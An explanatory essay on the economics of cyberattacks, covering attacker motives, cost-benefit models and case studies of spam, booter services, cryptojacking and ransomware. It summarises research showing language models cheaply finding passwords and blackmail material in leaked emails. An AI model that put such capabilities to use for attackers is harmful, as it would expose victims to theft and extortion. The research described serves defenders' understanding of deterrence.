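# What motivates attackers, and which costs deter them: profit, status, curiosity, ideology and state interest

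## What attackers want and what an attack costs them

People break into computer systems or get round software restrictions for money, for standing among their peers, out of curiosity, for a political cause or in the service of a state. Defenders can seldom make these attacks impossible, but they can usually make them take more money or work, fail more often or carry a greater risk of arrest. How much this helps depends on which attackers give up. If an attack takes ten times as much money or work, a thief who makes a small profit on each victim will probably stop. An intelligence agency may hardly notice, and a hobbyist who likes hard puzzles may become more interested.

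Developers of AI models face the same question. Their misuse safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and identity checks that keep users from getting harmful help from a model. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its developer meant it to refuse. (Owners of phones and consoles use the same word for a way to run software that the maker forbids.) Even a safeguard that can be broken takes time, effort or money to break, so its value depends on which attackers this deters.

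### The decision rule

The economics of crime has a simple way of posing the problem. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and other resources elsewhere. On this view criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, only in their benefits and costs. For attacks, the rule becomes: go ahead when

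p · V − c − q · F > u

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V the value of success, c the cost of mounting the attack, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. The last term, u, is the value of the next-best option, which may be another target, another method or lawful work.

The version above adapts Becker's rule by splitting the gain from an offence into p·V − c, because most technical defences act on the chance of success or on the cost. Becker wrote the gain as one quantity, "monetary plus psychic", and for an offender indifferent to risk, the expected income is that gain minus the chance of conviction times the punishment. He discussed costs in a later lecture, noting that criminals spend money on weapons and time on planning, and that a rational thief would spend up to the amount he stands to steal. *The Economics of Hacking* (Hui and Zhou, 2020) applies Becker's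 rule to hackers in much the same form, with direct costs already subtracted from the gain.

In this invented example, an attacker who wants only money succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), earns $300 from each success and spends $100 on each attempt. The example leaves out, for now, the risk of arrest and what he could earn doing something else. An attempt brings in $150 on average, so he makes $50 and carries on. He breaks even when the cost reaches $150. A new defence that doubles his cost to $200 makes him lose $50 per attempt on average, which is enough to stop him, so the defender needs far less than a tenfold increase.

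If the attacker also faces a 1% chance of a $2,000 penalty, his expected profit falls by $20, to $30. If lawful work would pay him $20 for the same hours, the attack is still worth more to him, but he gives up once its cost passes $110. A small rise in cost can therefore be enough to make an attacker quit if he has decent alternatives and some fear of arrest.

### When the prize is not money

Prestige changes the calculation because V can grow with difficulty. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a stronger lock halves the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25 but triples the prestige of opening it, from the equivalent of $300 to $900. The expected prize rises from $150 to $225. Even if the cost rises from $100 to $150, the attempt is now worth $75 instead of $50. In *The Economics of Computer Hacking*, Leeson and Coyne (2005) model hacking for fame as a market that rewards hackers with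 recognition, and observe that bigger, harder, newer or more devastating hacks bring more notoriety.

But hackers can also make a name for themselves with attacks that take little skill. Leeson and Coyne describe "Mafiaboy", a 15-year-old who used ready-made programs to crash large websites in February 2000, which cost their owners $1.7 billion. In *The external attack*, Radcliff (2004) quotes Max Kilger, who studies hackers' motives, as saying that competence determines status among hackers, yet she also reports that most attackers of corporate networks look for the weakest link. A harder target may therefore attract some status-seekers and send others to easier targets.

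Someone who enjoys the attempt itself gets part of the reward whether or not the attack works. The rule therefore needs a separate term for enjoyment that is not multiplied by p, and hours that a thief would count as a cost become a benefit. Simon Vallor, whose case the Australian Institute of Criminology describes, wrote three computer viruses "to see whether I could do it"; a British court sentenced him to two years in prison. Hui and Zhou point to a subtler sign of such motives. One study found that hackers tend to vary their methods and the regions they attack, which is hard to explain if they only want profit, because specialising should be more profitable.

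A political aim alters u, the value of the attacker's next-best option. If several methods would serve the cause, the next-best option is another attack, and a defence against one method mainly changes which one the attacker chooses. Suppose method A is worth 50 to the attacker, method B is worth 40, and not attacking is worth 0. A defence that reduces the value of A by 20 leads the attacker to switch to B, and the public gains only if B does less harm than A. Such a shift to another target, method or place is called displacement, and it is a central worry in the study of terrorism.

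The same rule applies to states, but on a larger scale. If a ministry values a piece of intelligence at $50 million and has an even chance of getting it, raising the cost of the operation from $100,000 to $1 million reduces its expected net value by less than 4%. A defender who hopes to change the ministry's decision has to change something other than the financial cost.

### What counts as a cost

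"Cost" covers more than spending, and the kinds enter the rule in different places.

| Kind of cost | Where it enters | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Money | c | equipment, tools, stolen data bought from others |
| Time | c | hours of planning and work |
| Skill | c or p | months of learning, or a lower chance of success without it |
| Failure | p | attempts that come to nothing |
| Exposure | q, and later p | a lost disguise, or a method that defenders now know |
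| Punishment | F | fines, prison |
| Loss of audience | V | no one left to applaud, or supporters who turn away |

Attackers can substitute some of these costs for others. The Honeynet Project's *The Social Dynamics of Hacking* (2012) describes a large population of semi-skilled attackers who can use and adapt tools but lack the proficiency or the interest to make them. For these people, skill is a barrier only until someone else shares or sells a tool. Money can replace skill too. *The Economics of Online Crime* (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, 2009) surveys markets where a buyer could get bank account credentials for $10 to $100 without stealing them himself.

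The effect of a cost also depends on whether an attacker pays it once or for every victim. Hui and Zhou distinguish mass attacks, such as phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords), from targeted ones, such as a break-in at a chosen firm. In a mass attack, the same work covers thousands of victims, so adding one more costs almost nothing. A targeted attack needs new work each time, and each one may leave evidence for the police. A defence that adds a dollar per victim can therefore hurt a mass attacker badly, while one that adds $10,000 to the upfront cost may not, if he can spread it over enough victims.

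### Denial and punishment

Defenders can act on these terms before or after an attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack more expensive (raising c) or less likely to succeed (lowering p). Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards, through q and F. Hui and Zhou make the same distinction between the precautions that defenders take in advance and the sanctions that governments impose later. Unlike punishment, denial works even when nobody can identify or find the attacker.

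Deterrence is weak online mainly because attackers are hard to find. According to Leeson and Coyne, US law in 2005 allowed up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for most first hacking offences, so F was not small. But Hui and Zhou cite an estimate by the head of the FBI's cyber division that victims reported only about 10% of security incidents. Even when an attack is reported, investigators may trace it to a false identity or to a country that will not help. Cooperation between countries seems to matter. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) estimate that the international Convention on Cybercrime cut attacks that flood websites with traffic by at least 11.8%, but they found no similar effect where countries had opted out of helping one another.

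Offenders apparently respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, although the rule as written treats a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $200 fine as equal. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly hold this view about conviction and sentencing, and he cites estimates for seven kinds of felony in the United States that usually support it. He infers that these offenders like risk. Punishment can also add to the fame that some attackers want. US authorities arrested the hacker Kevin Mitnick several times, and according to Leeson and Coyne he gained books about him, a television interview and followers who broke into the *New York Times* website in his support.

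Denial does not always lower p as planned. Hui and Zhou cite work by Miller and Tucker (2011) on American healthcare, where encrypting patient data was associated with more breaches, apparently because staff became careless or dishonest once the data was encrypted.

Defenders can raise the remaining term, u, by making lawful work more attractive. Moore and colleagues describe capable online criminals as educated people in places with poor job prospects and ineffective policing, and Leeson and Coyne suggest subsidies for legitimate security firms. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviews a Dutch study of adults suspected of cybercrime between 2000 and 2012. The study found that having a job lowered the likelihood of offending by 10%, but that a job in IT raised it by 14%. The reviewers attribute the increase to knowledge and access, so an IT job may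 make attacks easier even though it gives a person something to lose.

### Sorting the motives

Leeson and Coyne divide hackers into "good" ones, who break in illegally but tell the owners about the weaknesses they find, fame-driven ones and "greedy" ones, who work on whichever side of the law pays better. The scheme suits economists because they can analyze fame as an incentive in much the same way as money. It is least developed for hackers motivated by neither, and Leeson and Coyne admit that they have not given this group enough attention.

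Kilger's longer list, MEECES, stands for money, ego, entertainment, cause, entrance to a social group, and status. According to O'Reilly's *Motives of Attackers*, he adapted it from MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego), which counterintelligence agencies use. The Australian Institute of Criminology objects that he trimmed the analysis to fit the acronym and gave too little room to intellectual curiosity. Neither scheme properly covers states. A taxonomy by Marcus Rogers, which Edwards and colleagues set out, includes state-sponsored "information warriors" and political activists, but it sorts people partly by skill and position, so novices and disgruntled employees have their own classes.

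Profit, status, curiosity, ideology and state interest cover most of the motives in these lists. Revenge doesn't fit these categories well, though Edwards and colleagues find it in many studies. Someone with a grudge against a particular employer gains nothing by attacking an easier target instead.

No classification of attackers by motive fits them for long. In the late 1980s members of a West German hacker group stole information from US government computers and sold it to the KGB, so a single case involved hobbyists, money and a state. Members of the Legion of Doom, a hacker gang famous in the same decade, later set up a security company. Motives can also change across attackers as a whole. Moore and colleagues date the rise of online crime as a serious industry to about 2004, before which amateurs seeking "bragging rights" caused much of the trouble.

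### What hackers say about themselves

In July 2000, Bernadette Schell and colleagues surveyed more than 200 hackers about their motives at two American conventions, H2K in New York and DefCon 8 in Las Vegas, using anonymous questionnaires and some interviews. Leeson and Coyne report that 36% said they hacked to advance network, software and computer capabilities and 34% to solve puzzles or challenges. No respondent named fame, and Hui and Zhou report that 4% gave making money as their main reason.

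That last figure is hard to believe. Leeson and Coyne note that other research, security experts and hackers themselves all rank peer recognition among the leading motives, and they warn that hackers are notorious for lying to researchers, some of them for fun. Embarrassment may be a simpler explanation, since few people in any trade will write down that they do it to be admired. The sample also included only people willing to attend a public convention, which professional thieves have reason to avoid.

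Victims describe attackers' motives differently from the hackers themselves. In a 2004 Australian survey, 40% of those asked about attacks on them attributed at least one to a wish to demonstrate skill, and 18% to financial gain. These answers are guesses, mostly by people who had never met their attacker, and are no more trustworthy than the hackers' own accounts.

Later surveys have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues describe one by Hyslip and Holt, who in 2018 contacted 59,009 account holders at services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Only 821 answered at least part of the survey. When they rated their own skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10 and the next most common was 1. Of the 230 who gave their motives, 60% said they were testing systems, 41% wanted to affect an online game or an opponent in it, and 26% had a political purpose, so many had more than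 one reason. In an older survey of 729 self-described hackers, 26.5% claimed to have broken into the sites of secret agencies.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for evidence that does not depend on self-report or volunteers. Records of what attackers did after one of their costs rose provide such evidence. These records can still mislead, because several costs often change at once and an attacker who disappears from one place may have moved to another.

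## How thin profit margins make an attacker give up

A thief who attacks for money decides whether to attack based on his profit margin, which is what the attack earns minus what it costs. That margin is often much thinner than the technical ease of the attack suggests.

### An attack has to pay on average

Most people online ignore most security advice and come to no regular harm, even though security engineers often assume that an attacker will find and use the weakest point in a system. Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Someone who attacks a whole population cannot know in advance who will fall for a trick. He pays for every attempt, including the failures, so the attack has to make a profit on average.

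Their example is the name of the victim's dog. An attacker who knows it may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding the dog's name for a million people would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name costs $1 to find and that one in 10,000 gives access to an account worth $500. The attacker would spend $1 million to get into 100 accounts and earn $50,000, so someone seeking a profit would have no reason to try.

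Herley develops the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, where he counts finding victims and turning access into money among the attacker's costs. Breaking in is often the easier part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley also cites an estimate that a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

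### The cost of finding victims

A thief cannot tell in advance who will fall for a trick and has money he can take. He has to rely on signs such as an address or an occupation, and how well these work depends on what share of the population is worth attacking. If 10,000 people in a million are profitable targets, and the signs fit 9,000 of them and 1,000 other people, nine attacks in ten succeed. If only 10 people in the million are profitable, the same signs fit nine of them but still about 1,000 others, so fewer than one attack in 100 succeeds.

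Herley gives an even lower success rate for this case, 0.09%, but he uses a shortcut for Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) that fails when the starting chance is as high as 90%. The full calculation gives about 0.9%, which is still too low for a thief who needs one success in 20.

The thief can respond by attacking only people who show stronger signs of being profitable. If a fraction T of his attacks must succeed, and a fraction d of the population is profitable, those signs must be about T/d times as common among profitable targets as among other people. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, that ratio is 500. For comparison, according to figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades and millions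 of cases to learn from.

When profitable targets become rarer, an attacker has to rely on stronger signs to pick them out, and these signs miss more of them. A tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets therefore generally cuts his return more than tenfold, because he finds a smaller share of a smaller group. For example, a hypothetical thief who can spot half of 1,000 profitable targets earns from 500 people. If the number of targets falls to 100 and he has to rely on signs that only one in ten of them shows, he earns from 10 people, and his income falls fiftyfold.

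Defenders can exploit thin profit margins without blocking any attacks. Herley suggests creating fake online bank accounts solely to waste attackers' effort. People who answer scam emails with no intention of paying have the same effect.

### What a spammer can afford to spend

Spammers write to everyone instead of choosing victims, which makes sense only if sending is extremely cheap. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how cheap it has to be. They infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to sites they controlled. One site imitated an online pharmacy and recorded attempts to buy, but collected no names or card numbers.

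Over 26 days, the altered campaign sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails. It produced 28 orders, or one for every 12.5 million emails. All but one of the orders were for male-enhancement products. If the pharmacy had been real, they would have brought in $2,731.88.

Spread over 350 million emails, that revenue comes to about $7.80 per million, which is the most a spammer could pay to send them without losing money. Kanich and colleagues quote a market price of just under $80 per million, about ten times as much. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and lost about 90% of it. An advertiser working for the pharmacy would do even worse, because the pharmacy would probably keep about half of each sale. That would lower the break-even cost to $3.90 per million, which fits their conclusion that paid sending would have to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile.

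Storm still continued to send pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues think this is most likely because its operators ran the campaign themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The operators' main cost would then be labour, roughly the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimate that the whole network could generate about $3.5 million a year in sales. They extrapolated this figure from 28 orders, guessing that they had observed 1.5% of Storm, and they warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

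Even so, the break-even figure gives an idea of how small a cost would make spam unprofitable. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would add $10 per million, more than the campaign's entire revenue, while an ordinary person who sends 100 emails a day would pay about 37 cents a year. Researchers proposed charges of this kind in the early 1990s. But if spammers used botnets, the bill would go to the owners of the hijacked computers. Filters avoid this problem, and if they caught half of the spam that now gets through, revenue and the break-even cost would both halve.

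### The accounts of an online pharmacy

The pharmacies behind such advertising had wider profit margins than a hired spammer, but their margins were still modest. RX-Promotion, an affiliate programme, supplied the drugs, handled the payments and paid independent advertisers a commission for bringing in customers. It took in $7.8 million from March to September 2010, and its monthly balance sheets show where the money went.

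| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Overheads, such as staff, servers, marketing and fines | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

Costs took about 84% of revenue. A 10% rise in every cost would have halved profit to about 8% of revenue, and a 20% rise would have eliminated it. Doubling the cost of payment processing alone would have cut profit to about 3% of revenue.

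These calculations assume fixed prices and commissions. The programme could charge customers more or pay advertisers less, though either would probably reduce sales. The balance sheets suggest that the risk of a loss was real. Profit exceeded 30% of revenue in the best month, but the programme made a loss in at least one other, after it lost card processing for controlled drugs and had to pay large fines.

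Most of the advertisers earned very little. The median advertiser at RX-Promotion earned $428 a year in commissions, before paying for their own spam or websites, so even a small new cost could have persuaded them to stop. But the top 10% of advertisers brought in 75–90% of the revenue across RX-Promotion and two similar programmes, so a new cost could drive out most advertisers without stopping most of the advertising.

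### Why criminals keep old exploits

An attacker can also protect his profit margin by reusing an exploit, which is a working method or program that takes advantage of a flaw in a system. New exploits take skill and time to develop. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that an attacker will not invest in a new one while the old one still brings in enough money.

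In their model, he pays once for an exploit and then earns from every vulnerable machine that it reaches. The number of such machines shrinks as their owners install updates, but keeping the old exploit in use costs almost nothing. The best time to switch to a new one is

T* = (1/δ) · ln( C/r − M · δ/(λ + δ) )

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine and M the number of machines that only the new exploit would reach. The rate at which owners update their machines is λ, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which is high if he cares little about distant income. An expensive exploit lengthens the wait. A large number of new machines shortens it, as does higher revenue from each, and once the expression in the outer brackets falls to 1 he has no reason to wait at all. If he already has an exploit for one version of a program, a second flaw in the same version gives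 him no new machines, so he should leave it alone.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the security company Symantec, covering more than one million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw. A different flaw became more likely only after about 800 days. For browser plug-ins and office software, attackers rarely exploited a second flaw in the same version, as the model predicts, but the results for servers were mixed.

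*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had earlier reported that an exploit lasts about two years before a new one replaces it. That finding is hardly independent confirmation, because it came from the same Symantec platform. Symantec's products could record only the attacks they recognised, which probably makes new exploits look rarer than they were. The data are also from 2013.

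Separate evidence from a Russian criminal market fits the view that mass attackers watch their costs. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Allodi describes spending about six months building a false identity to enter the market, where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) gives his rule of thumb that when the price of an exploit doubles, the odds that criminals use it on a mass scale halve, so a 50% chance would drop to 33%. The cheapest products were exploit kits, which criminals rent for a few weeks at a time, and these also contained the oldest exploits. The link between price and use is a correlation from one market, and buyers may have had other reasons to avoid the expensive products.

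### What cheap AI labour changes

Much of an attacker's cost is skilled labour. If the cost of a new exploit in the work-averse model falls to zero, he can use any flaw whenever he likes, just as the traditional view assumes. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that large language models are making this kind of labour much cheaper. They start from a simple formula:

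value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

The formula explains why criminals have mostly left little-used software alone. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times cheaper to break. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exploit reaches 1% of a program's users and earns $10 from each. The small program brings in $1,000. If finding a flaw in it takes $5,000 worth of a human expert's time, the attacker would lose $4,000, so he leaves it alone. If a model does the same work for $200, he makes $800, even though the program and its defences haven't changed.

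Cheap labour can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, treat everyone much the same because studying each victim would take too long. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do this work, using half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. The model identified over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. Without human help, a model also discovered that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

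The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculate that the extra expense is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents to the attacker. Most passwords may be worth less than that, since Herley considers nearly all of those that don't open a bank account worthless to a thief. But the threshold falls as models get cheaper. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini did this task more precisely than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value.

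Anyone who relies on tedious work to keep criminals away therefore has to redo the sum whenever that work gets cheaper.

### Attackers who do not want money

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money, as do Carlini and colleagues. Allodi and colleagues do not specify the unit of revenue, so it could be praise on a hacker forum. But their prediction that attackers wait a long time before switching to a new exploit may not hold for attackers who want praise. A thief gets as much money from the thousandth victim of an old exploit as from the first, but a hacker probably gets little admiration for the thousandth use. He may want a new exploit long before the old one stops working.

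Attackers who want only access also don't have to turn it into money, which is the hardest part of a thief's work. Hackers once spent several hours breaking into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices. As Herley points out, anyone who tried to make money from this would probably have been disappointed, so an attacker who cared about profit would have left Honan alone.

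## What profit-seeking criminals did when the money was cut off

Because their profit margins are thin, criminals might be expected to give up when they lose part of their income. Banks, payment companies and a collapse in the price of a cryptocurrency have all cut criminals' income fairly suddenly. Researchers could therefore compare behaviour before and after, although nobody planned these events as experiments.

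A criminal who loses income may quit for good (exit), switch to another bank, product, victim or kind of crime (displacement), or stop until conditions improve (return). These outcomes can look the same for the first few weeks, because in each case the criminal has disappeared from where researchers are looking.

### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed links from three months of spam in 2010 and bought some of the goods to find which part of the spam business was hardest to replace. Most of what a spammer needed was cheap. Domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Western countries cost about $200.

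Banks were much scarcer. To accept cards, a shop needs an account at an acquiring bank, which collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. The researchers obtained transaction records for 76 purchases and found only 13 acquiring banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers could not find a middleman, even among those who specialise in risky businesses, who would open a new account in less than five days.

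This made the banks a promising target, but the shops might have switched to any of thousands of others. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed what happened when owners of well-known brands began to complain. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product and report the sale to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act or face fines.

The researchers had details of about 170 complaints, most of them from November 2011 onwards. They also made 429 successful purchases over two years from 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. All but a handful of the accounts named in complaints went out of use within 30 days. A test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars. The programme could lose much more, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky customer's revenue for three to six months,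 which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

McCoy and colleagues then checked where the next purchase went after an account fell out of use, with or without a complaint.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
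| Never succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

A complaint against a pharmacy usually led it to change banks but did not make it more likely to stop taking payments altogether. Complaints against software sellers seem to have had more effect, although the 38% represents only six accounts. The table probably understates closures because it counts accounts, not programmes. A programme that moves through five banks can appear five times, while one that closes appears as a failure only once.

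The operators' own messages are better evidence that the software trade collapsed. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this kind of software). A week later, he reported that all the programmes had closed.

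That was an exaggeration. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining, which left it with no grounds for further complaints. Another was seen taking payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used also ran into a financial crisis at about the same time, so the complaints were not the only cause of the closures.

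McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened. Any bank that accepted these sellers could therefore expect trouble within weeks. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies had a larger and more profitable trade to protect.

Moving still cost the pharmacies money. Some replaced Viagra and other brands with generic drugs that American customers might not recognise. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, which risked large fines. In 2010, nearly 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct label, but by the last two months of the study almost 70% carried a false one.

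Pharmacies also tried to keep investigators out by screening customers. After one programme began asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders went through. Other programmes accepted only existing customers, although repeat orders might make up just 30% of sales. The accounts of the pharmacy programme RX-Promotion suggest that such a drop in sales could turn its profit into a loss. It kept about 29% of its revenue before overheads, which took almost 13% and left a profit of about 16%. If sales fell to 30% of their former level, it would keep less than 9% of its old revenue before overheads, and would lose money unless it cut its overheads.

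Programmes tried replacing cards with money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, but these worked badly, and software sellers apparently had no success with any alternative. Pharmacies survived mainly because they could find another bank. Software sellers needed one just as much, but their opponent would soon close the new account too.

### Attack-for-hire services without PayPal

Booters are websites that rent out attacks which flood a victim's site with traffic. Many of their customers used to pay through PayPal. In 2014 a group of researchers monitored 23 booters and reported their accounts to PayPal, which froze accounts and any money in them. This made it much harder for booters to collect payments (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015).

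Before this campaign, a booter's PayPal account lasted about eight days on average, compared with about three afterwards. The share of services that could take PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to around 50% within two days and later to a low of about 10%, before settling between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 services closed, but most of the others switched to Bitcoin or another payment method, so fewer operators quit than lost access to PayPal.

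Using a leaked database, *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy) found that vDOS, one of the most successful booters, had earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), which quotes the paper's analysis, revenue peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before the payment campaign reached vDOS in 2015, and fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

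By August 2015, vDOS's monthly PayPal receipts had dropped by $12,458, or 44%, from their average over the previous five months. Bitcoin receipts rose by $6,360, which replaced about half the loss. vDOS then tried other companies that process card payments, but these brought in $18,167 in September 2015 and only $1,700 the following June. Attacks fell from nearly 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The attack records were incomplete, so the real peak may have been higher.

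Brunt and colleagues found that vDOS had extremely low costs, so its owners still made a good income on half the revenue and had little reason to close. The same fall in sales would have left RX-Promotion with a profit of less than 2% of its old revenue. vDOS continued until 2016, when Israeli police arrested two 18-year-olds on suspicion of running it.

An anonymous reader of KrebsOnSecurity's article objected that the owners may not have lost anything, because PayPal had been seizing their accounts for years and they generally received less than half of what customers paid through it. The reader gave no evidence, but a payment in the database is indeed not necessarily money that the owners managed to withdraw. The objection does not explain why the number of attacks fell.

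Customers reacted more strongly than the owners. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, a separate study of the vDOS database, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found that people who had paid by conventional methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Most were apparently unwilling to learn how to buy a new currency to hire an attack. Some may have gone to rival booters that still accepted PayPal, but a database from a single service would not record that. The fall in attacks at vDOS is therefore an upper limit on how much the loss of these customers reduced attacks overall.

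Seizing the websites had a shorter-lived effect. In December 2018, police in several countries seized 15 of the largest booters, but attack volume recovered within a few weeks. Customers still wanted attacks, and other operators could supply them.

### Mining in other people's browsers

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. Coinhive made this easy with a short script that website owners could add to their pages. While visitors browsed, the script used their computers to mine Monero, a currency that is hard to trace, and Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds. Coinhive intended the service to be lawful, but attackers put the script on their own sites without telling visitors, or planted it on other people's sites.

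Coinhive closed on 8 March 2019, saying it was no longer economically viable. The price of Monero had fallen by as much as 85% over the previous year, and a change to the currency's software had also reduced returns. Later that year, Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 websites that an earlier study had found mining. Only 24 were still mining, a drop of 99%.

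The currency had lost most of its value at almost the same time as cryptojackers lost their favourite tool, but they could have replaced the tool. The 24 remaining sites used eight other scripts, and a search for those scripts found 632 sites. If mining had still paid well, more of the original 2,770 would probably have switched. The researchers also rechecked a few sites that had run other miners besides Coinhive's, and these had stopped too.

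A low price also helps explain which sites continued. An earlier study had estimated that mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed longer than about five and a half minutes. If nothing else changed, an 85% fall in price would raise the threshold to about 37 minutes. Few people spend that long on an ordinary web page, but people watching a film do, and Varlioglu and colleagues found that cryptojackers mostly used free film sites.

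Some of the others stopped mining without anyone deciding to, because the tool no longer worked. In a manual check of 500 sites, 11.6% still contained Coinhive's script, which was trying to connect to a company that no longer existed. The sites' owners had presumably forgotten the script or never known about it. Another 68.8% had no mining script left, and 18.4% had gone offline. Victims cleaning up their own sites probably made some of the removals, so the removals are little evidence of what attackers wanted.

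The 99% figure also exaggerates the decline of cryptojacking as a whole. It is based on a list of sites that were mining in 2018, which could only get shorter because it left out sites that started later. The 632 sites show that mining continued elsewhere, though on a much smaller scale than in November 2017, when more than 30,000 sites carried Coinhive's script.

Monero's price rose again in 2025 and 2026, so browser mining should have returned if cryptojackers had stopped mainly because the price was low. If they had stopped mainly because they lost Coinhive, it should have stayed rare until someone offered an equally convenient replacement. A survey from 2019 can't show which happened, so the case is good evidence that cryptojackers stopped when mining paid badly, but not that they quit permanently.

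### More ransomware attacks, fewer ransoms

Ransomware gangs have also been earning less per attack, but the number of attacks they claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid that year. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives the company's earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022 and 62.8% for 2024.

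Total ransomware payments hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's estimates of about $820 million for 2025 and $892 million for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, just as its 2024 estimate grew from an initial $813 million. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, so with either 2025 figure, the average claimed attack brought in roughly a third less than in 2024.

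More recent figures from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, follow the same pattern. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026. A Coveware specialist put the share at 19% in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). Among clients whose data the attackers stole but did not lock, 15% paid. For the third quarter, Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) gives Coveware's rate as fewer than one in four, so it may have risen slightly.

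Coveware's rates are lower than Chainalysis's 28% estimate for 2025, but the two are not directly comparable because Coveware sees only organisations that hire it.

Ransomware attacks are at a record high. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims listed on the gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, and the number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports another count of 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier. Gangs have reasons to exaggerate, and victims had confirmed only 247 of these attacks. But a third count, by Nord Security, also increased, by 50% from a year earlier.

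These figures rule out a simple version of the profit theory, in which less money per attack always means fewer attacks. They don't show that attackers are losing money, because the cost of an attack appears to have fallen too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) quotes a Nord Security researcher who says the two largest gangs have begun stealing data without encrypting it. This is faster and simpler, so a group can attack many more victims with the same effort. AI tools may be reducing the work further.

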